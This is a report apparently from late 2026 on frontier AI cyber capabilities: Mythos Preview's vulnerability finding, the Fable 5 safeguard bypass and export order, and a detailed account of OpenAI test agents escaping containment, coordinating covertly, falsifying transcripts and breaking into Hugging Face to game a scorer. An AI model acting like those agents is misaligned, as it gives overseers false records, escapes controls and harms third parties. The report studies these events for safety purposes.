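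The evidence on exploits from Epoch, AISI and Anthropic is consistent, and none of the sceptics' findings contradicts it. Nine weeks after the announcement, there was little reason left to doubt that Mythos Preview was a large advance in that skill, at least against targets without active defenders. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two days before Epoch's analysis, was only modestly better on the same kinds of test.

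### Finding vulnerabilities, and paying to look for them

Discovery was harder to judge because no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code was difficult enough to separate the best models. Carlini and colleagues had looked for new flaws in real software partly because a model may remember old ones from its training data. A new flaw proves that the model found it rather than remembered it, but not that an earlier model would have missed it.

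Epoch therefore looked at public records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The number of vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These counts were likely to grow, since a vulnerability may enter the public record some time after it is discovered.

These organisations had also started to search much harder. Suppose a company finds 10 serious flaws a month by running 1,000 searches with an old model. It might find about 36 by running the same number of searches with a better model, or by using free credits to run 3,600 with the old one. The public record would look the same either way. Anthropic's $100 million in credits made increased searching a plausible explanation, and OpenAI was paying for similar work through a programme called Daybreak.

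Mozilla had the same difficulty. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the model without knowing how much work went into each search. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new class of flaw.

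One of Anthropic's internal tests came closer to a fair comparison. Anthropic ran each model once at each of about 7,000 points where outside data enters open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. The difference was therefore proportionally much larger for the most severe outcomes than for simple crashes.

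Cost could reverse part of this advantage. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. If both models used the same amount of text per run, the cost of the Mythos Preview runs that produced 595 crashes would cover five Opus 4.6 runs at each point. The extra runs would find some of the same crashes again, so Opus 4.6 would find fewer than five times as many, but it might catch up. XBOW found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money.

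Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. False alarms matter because a person has to check each one. For example, a model might recognise 90% of real flaws but also flag 5% of sound passages. In a program with 10,000 passages and five flaws, it would find four or five of the flaws and raise about 500 false alarms. A model with a tenth as many false alarms would save its users most of the checking, even if it found no more flaws.

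There is still little evidence for this advantage. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. But Mozilla had earlier received 112 reports from Opus 4.6, all of them correct. Those reports were an easy case because they concerned memory errors, which automatic tools can confirm. Anthropic published no comparable review of Opus 4.6's severity ratings, so it is unclear whether a confirmation rate of 62.4% is an improvement.

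### The sceptics' strongest cases

The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, which counts against the idea that only a frontier model can do so. But recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it in a large program without also flagging sound code. The evidence would be stronger if the small models had searched the same programs from scratch and raised few false alarms.

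The best-known test by a sceptic involved curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (May 2026) that Mythos Preview had found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. He called the announcement an "amazingly successful marketing stunt" and saw no evidence that this setup found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the AI tools previously used on curl.

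Curl was an unusually hard test because many people and tools had already examined its code. Epoch accepted the result and inferred that earlier AI tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found there.

Later events at curl make that inference less secure. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts in November, Stenberg described a flood of reports from people using AI, most of them accurate. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, while stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl* lists nine for all of 2025. Some of the 81 may predate the Mythos scan, and others may be in code written later, so the figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the model missed. But curl evidently still had many flaws that AI could help find. Later models may have been better than Mythos Preview, or the original scan may not have elicited all it could do, and one scan of one program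 isn't enough to tell which.

The later reports also support one of the sceptics' complaints. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labelled things as vulnerabilities far too readily. He did not know which model had written them, so they are not a second test of Mythos Preview. However, reviewers had found a similar tendency to overrate findings in Anthropic's larger sample in May.

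The disagreement over GPT-5.5 largely disappeared once people compared the same versions on tests that were hard enough. Settling the argument over discovery would require a different kind of test. Someone would have to give an old model and a new one the same code, the same budget and equally good tools, and then have experts check everything both models found.

### Acting before the answer was known

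Software owners could repair a flaw that Mythos Preview had found without knowing how the model compared with its predecessors. By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its patches to keep growing for some time. Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

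Banks also used the model while the argument about it was still going on. JPMorganChase was among the launch partners. At one partner bank, which Anthropic does not name, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The case shows that the model was useful, but a cheaper one might also have worked.

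Governments took different positions, partly because they had different access. UK AISI used its own results to repeat familiar advice to install security updates, control who has access and keep thorough logs. That advice would have been sound even if Anthropic had exaggerated. The US government ran its own tests of the model. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic had blocked access for China and apparently for the European Union too, so European officials had to rely largely on what others published.

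On 2 June, nine days before Epoch's analysis, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and waiting for a definitive answer would have used up part of that time. Anthropic also warned that some of those developers might release their models without adequate safeguards.

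Patches did not keep pace with discoveries. By 22 May, open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Many reports were only weeks old, which explains some of the gap, but several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

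Curl's maintainers were under similar strain by the autumn, as many people using many different models sent in reports. From 26 October, the project asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws before the project released a fix.

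## Claude Fable 5: a government order three days after release

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the company did not yet have strong enough filters. By June it believed it did, and on Tuesday 9 June it released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Anthropic and the government then disagreed about what a single report by Amazon researchers had proved.

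### From the warning to the shutdown

The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, The Decoder reports. Amazon's warning was hard to dismiss because the company was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Claude through its cloud service.

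The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Fortune (2026) summarises a post from that weekend by David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

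The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, but kept the controls on Fable 5 (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the remaining controls by letter. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations.

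### Two readings of the same report

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards separated Fable, the public product, from Mythos, which Anthropic reserved for trusted partners. According to Fortune, officials held that the bypass of those safeguards unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes their concern that a bypass would give Fable the abilities of Mythos.

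Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the bypass narrow and said it had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

On 30 June Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed something it had left out of its first statement: in one case, Fable 5 had written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, every model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

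Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, read Amazon's report and called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Her opinion supports Anthropic's reading, though Anthropic had asked her to review the report.

The government said less about its evidence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department's letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but did not explain what the models would help those users do. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department. He did not compare Fable 5 with other models.

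Both sides also had reasons to favour their own reading. In March the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, though a court later paused the designation. On 1 June, according to News Anyway (2026), Anthropic had announced that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A dangerous flaw in its main product would have been bad news for investors.

### What one bypass can prove

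A single working bypass proves that a model's safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic had said as much when it launched Fable 5, and Reddie (2026) thinks no current model can have perfect safeguards (*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that US government auditors bypassed the safeguards of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that spring, but ran too few trials to compare them. If one bypass were reason enough to withdraw a model, all four companies would have had to withdraw theirs.

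The danger depends on what the bypass adds:

added risk = what attackers can do with the bypass − what they can do without it

Suppose 100 tasks would be useful to an attacker. Public models can do 40 of them, and Mythos 5 can do 70, including those 40. A narrow bypass that unlocks five of those 40 in Fable 5 doesn't let the attacker do anything new, while a broad one that unlocks all 70 lets them do 30 more tasks. Someone who sees a bypass work on one of the 40 can't tell whether it is narrow or broad.

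Anthropic's comparison showed that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy, but not whether the bypass would also work on harder tasks, which was what worried the officials. To find out, testers would have had to try the same bypass on tasks that only a model of Mythos 5's class can do. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to that class, but its account does not describe such a test.

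Pre-release testing is some evidence that the bypass was narrow. The US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. However, many of those attacks may have been variations on a few ideas.

Strict filters do not show that a model is low-risk either. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, but they also had more dangerous capabilities to block. A filter that misses one dangerous request in 100 on a very capable model may leave more risk than one that misses ten in 100 on a weak model.

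The answer also changes as other tools improve. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, using Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021, as an example. A jailbreak that helped someone find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Amazon's findings, as Anthropic describes them, would also get the lowest rating. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and still had a commercial interest in how it rated jailbreaks. But when Commerce issued its order, developers and governments had no common standard for rating them.

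### How the dispute ended

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The company says the filter blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure covers one known technique and excludes bypasses that nobody has found yet. A persistent attacker's chance of success could also be higher than 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts may not be independent, since a filter that catches a request once will often catch it again. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to spot and stop repeated attacks.

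The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8. Because attacks are rare, the filter could block far more harmless requests than attacks even if its error rate is low.

The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, as does the report that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". As reported, CAISI's verdict covers the safeguards as a whole and does not confirm the 99% figure. It also applies to the old safeguards, which the government had treated as inadequate on 12 June. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but the public does not know which test results led officials to approve it.

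According to Lutnick's letter, which Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes from Reuters, Anthropic also accepted conditions. It agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them.

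The outcome is consistent with both the government's account and Anthropic's. The government lifted the order once Anthropic fixed the flaw, as Sacks had said it would. The model returned with its abilities intact and one more filter, which fits Anthropic's claim that the flaw was minor. The first outside evidence of the bypass reached the government two days after release, but the two sides never publicly agreed on how much risk the bypass added.

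### Review before release after the Fable order

The executive order of 2 June had made government review before release voluntary. Ten days later, companies learned what could happen if officials objected to a model already on the market. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure. Anthropic's experience suggests that taking part in government review offers limited protection, since the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, had explicitly approved the model's release.

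In June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI postponed the full public launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had no objection to extensive safety testing, but wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Everyone outside that group had to wait longer for their first chance to test the model.

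On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and called this its policy for every new frontier model.

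How much access UK AISI lost is uncertain. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, so the institute may have been excluded by a general restriction rather than singled out. The institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

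The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had not covered Google. The Indian Express quotes his warning that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

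A second government's tests matter most when the first is a party to the dispute. In this dispute, a British comparison of Fable 5 with other models would have come from neither Anthropic nor the department that issued the order.

### Acting first and checking later

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the order. If officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later, because the company can restore the service but nobody can undo a successful attack.

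How strong this case is depends on the odds and the stakes. Let p be the chance that the bypass is broad, H the expected damage for each day that a model with a broad bypass stays online, and C the daily cost of a suspension. Suspending the model makes sense as long as

p · H > C

If H were $1 billion and C $20 million, a 2% chance would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why officials might act on weak evidence. On the evening of 12 June, officials had warnings from Amazon and several other companies, and could reasonably have put the chance above 2%.

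But by the same reasoning, they should revise p as evidence comes in. Anthropic had said from the start that GPT-5.5 could match the results in Amazon's report. The government could have checked that quickly, since GPT-5.5 was on sale to the public. If the check had cut p to 1%, the expected damage would have fallen to $10 million a day, half the cost of the suspension. The argument for acting early justifies a pause of a few days better than one of 18, unless the government's own tests found that the bypass reached further. The government has published no such finding with its decision.

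The pause did considerable harm. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Companies that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks or more, a harm that Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* stresses. Investors and technology executives warned that the freeze gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. That harm was probably smaller, because 18 days is short compared with Chinese developers' lag of several months, and Anthropic could keep developing its models during the freeze. Rivals also could not train on Fable 5's answers while it was offline.

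An export control was also a poor fit for the problem. Hackers of any nationality can misuse a model, but the order covered only foreigners. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the department had the power to issue the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible. The Harvard Law Review essay is more doubtful, because users receive only the model's answers and the department's earlier rules had treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. At least one company sued on 23 June.

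The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Kessler confirmed that his bureau had sent this letter without such a review, and said that the letter did not require one. Officials from those departments might have asked for the missing comparison before the order went out, although a review would have taken time.

The shutdown also made it harder for outsiders to learn about Fable 5, which they had been able to use for three days. Until July, independent researchers could not try to reproduce the bypass or compare Fable 5 with other models, so the two parties in the dispute held the best evidence on whether the order was justified.

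## The Hugging Face intrusion: learning a system's dispositions from an incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this, whereas the Fable 5 dispute a month earlier concerned what people could make a model do once they got round its safeguards. OpenAI had set up the test to measure a capability, but investigators learned more from it about the agents' dispositions.

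The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark whose creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks have no solution. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open internet access. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

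METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and the company never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The evidence therefore comes entirely from systems that were not available to customers.

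### The order of discovery

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI received a security alert about unusual activity on its internal network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, which meant the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

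OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the intrusion on 21 July. It called the internal model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon have it, but corrected this a week later. It also said that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. Later evidence complicated that explanation.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published its joint investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. By then it had been clear for five weeks who was responsible, and the reports dealt mainly with how the agents had behaved and why.

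Three researchers had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but their analysis used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. The two sides had agreed on seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July. These did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR considers such questions part of a full investigation, which could take weeks or months.

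### Earlier warnings and the Medicare case

OpenAI had seen parts of the behaviour well before the attack. According to its technical report, an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and its message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

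On 4 July the agents used an internal service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI investigated and rebuilt the service, erasing the board as a side effect. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built another board. The leaders who handled the failure had not known about the first board or understood what it meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

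A developer's private information is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. One team at OpenAI saw the messages in late May, but a different team had the power to stop the tests. OpenAI took about eight more weeks to link its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had none of OpenAI's records but found the attack on its own servers within days.

Discovery can take longer still. A separate incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it at least a month later, in August, and notified the Australian government in September, at least two months and possibly almost four after the incident. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the time between discovery and notification. To discover incidents sooner, a developer has to monitor its agents closely enough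 to notice what they have done.

### How METR inferred a motive

METR's researchers had over 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They traced messages to the agents that wrote them, so they could compare what an agent told the others with its chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and sorting, and the researchers checked selected passages.

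There is reason to think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that graded them. To pass a task, an agent must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, called the flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. Many had decided that their own task was impossible, so they had no honest way to pass that check.

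Learning how the scorer worked might have solved this problem, whereas stealing more answers would not have. The agents' other projects fit this explanation, since most of the activity on the board before the attack was aimed at fooling the scorer, such as by swapping the target software for an easier version or falsifying the record of what an agent had done. Agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked.

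The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by just submitting it. An observer who knew only the real scoring rules would have had trouble explaining the attack, because it could not improve the agents' scores. Explaining it requires knowing what the agents believed the rules were, and the evidence for that is in their messages and reasoning.

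METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
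| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agent had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%. The second group is ambiguous because an agent might want a record of another run either for the answer it contained or for what it revealed about the scoring.

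### How sure METR could be

METR concluded only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer. The 100 agents it sampled all joined in a single hour, and the few that had started the attack earlier may have had different reasons from the hundreds that followed. The sample's size is a smaller source of doubt, since a random sample of 100 would give the 60% a confidence interval of roughly 50% to 69%.

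The labels may also be wrong, and METR had no time to check them carefully. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model deliberately misled the researchers, though they saw no sign of this.

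More data changed the findings considerably. On their second visit, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. They asked for more, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. It showed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to make it look as if they had run different commands. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such changes. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful falsification would be harder to detect. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, but either kind of falsification makes the transcripts less reliable for investigators.

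Researchers could have tested the motive directly by giving the internal model the same impossible tasks and telling some agents that only the flag counted. If those agents had submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone, the case for METR's reading would be much stronger. METR could not run this experiment because OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident, even for its own researchers. This prevented further harm, but it also left outsiders with only the record of one event.

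### What else the record allows

OpenAI's first explanation was partly right. Most of the 100 agents sought solutions or other agents' records, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. It also acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. Both explanations describe reward hacking, but they differ on what the agents thought they still needed to pass.

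A more innocent reading has less support. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were not explicitly hacking Hugging Face and may not even have thought of their work as cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be accurate about its conduct, but METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another acknowledged the same limit, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

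Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. A few refused on ethical grounds. Between three and six considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did. Even agents that were hacking observed some limits. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, another vetoed the idea as manipulation. The agents evidently knew they were breaking rules, but little in the record suggests that they wanted to cause harm.

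Working in a group may also explain part of the agents' behaviour. Agents gave one another assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that the agents had learned to follow such requests when OpenAI trained them to collaborate. If so, a lone agent with an impossible task might have tried to cheat without attacking another company. METR's transcripts are not enough to test this, because OpenAI had selected most of them by searching for contact with the board. A test would also need transcripts of similar agents that never found the board.

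### From an incident to a rate

The attack shows that agents built on these models can break into a real company without being told to, but not how often they would. Dividing the 700 agents that attacked by the tens of thousands OpenAI launched would give a rate of a few per cent at most, but the 700 cases were not independent. One agent found a way in and shared it, and hundreds joined, so for estimating a rate the incident is closer to one event than to 700.

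The rate also depends on the configuration. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate "could" fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and system prompt that customers get. This wording doesn't specify the usual reduction, and OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary. If the rate fell from 20% to 0.2%, for example, a million such runs would still produce about 2,000 attacks. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1,500 runs without an attack to show that the rate was no higher than 0.2%.

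In its follow-up, UK AISI examined 122 runs in which agents had live internet access and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them. Because actions in the same run can share a cause, the number of runs is the better basis for a rate. Ten out of 122 is about 8%, with a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. A single run could account for as many as 10 of the 19 actions. The total also combines different models, so the rate for any one model may be higher or lower than 8%. The count doesn't show how serious the actions were.

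This count is better evidence of frequency than the Hugging Face attack, because it includes the 112 runs in which agents did nothing unsanctioned. But it measures the rate for the tasks, instructions and safeguards in those runs, and customers use agents for many other things. The rate in ordinary use is a weighted average:

rate in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here each w is the share of sessions of one kind, and each r is the rate of unsanctioned actions in those sessions. Suppose one customer session in 10,000 resembles UK AISI's runs and has a rate of 8%. Such sessions add 8 cases per million sessions overall. If all other sessions have a rate of 1 in 100,000, they add about 10 more, which exceeds the number from the kind of session that was tested. These shares and the second rate are invented. UK AISI's count cannot be used to estimate the real values, which would require the developer's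 records of customer sessions.

The runs help testers decide what precautions a similar test needs. If 8% of runs with live internet access involve an unsanctioned action, a tester planning 50 such runs should expect an unsanctioned action in about four of them, and should arrange supervision before the first run starts.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI looked for the origins of the behaviour in its training records, which METR's investigation did not cover. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more frequent. Training rewarded some of this conduct. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

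The tests had then given the agents many opportunities to behave this way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board. A company that wants to measure the most a model can do will naturally set hard tasks and allow plenty of time, and these conditions can also bring out misconduct.

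More of the automatic graders OpenAI uses in training now assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward agents that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their permissions when they find new tools or exposed login details during a long task.

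Such training could make misconduct rarer, or it could teach agents to hide it. Song and colleagues describe a system that learned to obscure its plans to exploit the scoring. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If OpenAI keeps to this, agents are less likely to learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and investigators can continue to learn from that reasoning.

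In its tests, OpenAI isolated agents more strictly from the internet and from one another. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These monitors had not been running on the July tests. If a monitor raises a severe alarm, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff had identified the message board but let the test continue.

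OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But by the time it reviewed the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. The next incident would be harder to catch than a known one because it may look different.

The incident also slowed OpenAI's development of new models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the internal model and its derivatives. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. During the pause it strengthened the security of its research systems and tested that security with its own attacks. When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company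 was using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.

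## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: one model, several measurements

Outside testers had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol even before it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. METR (2026) published its results on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI launched the model and published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, followed on 3 September. Competent testers got very different figures for each model because they scored the same behaviour differently, put different software around the model or tested it in different situations.

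### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length refers to human working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for four hours.

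To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

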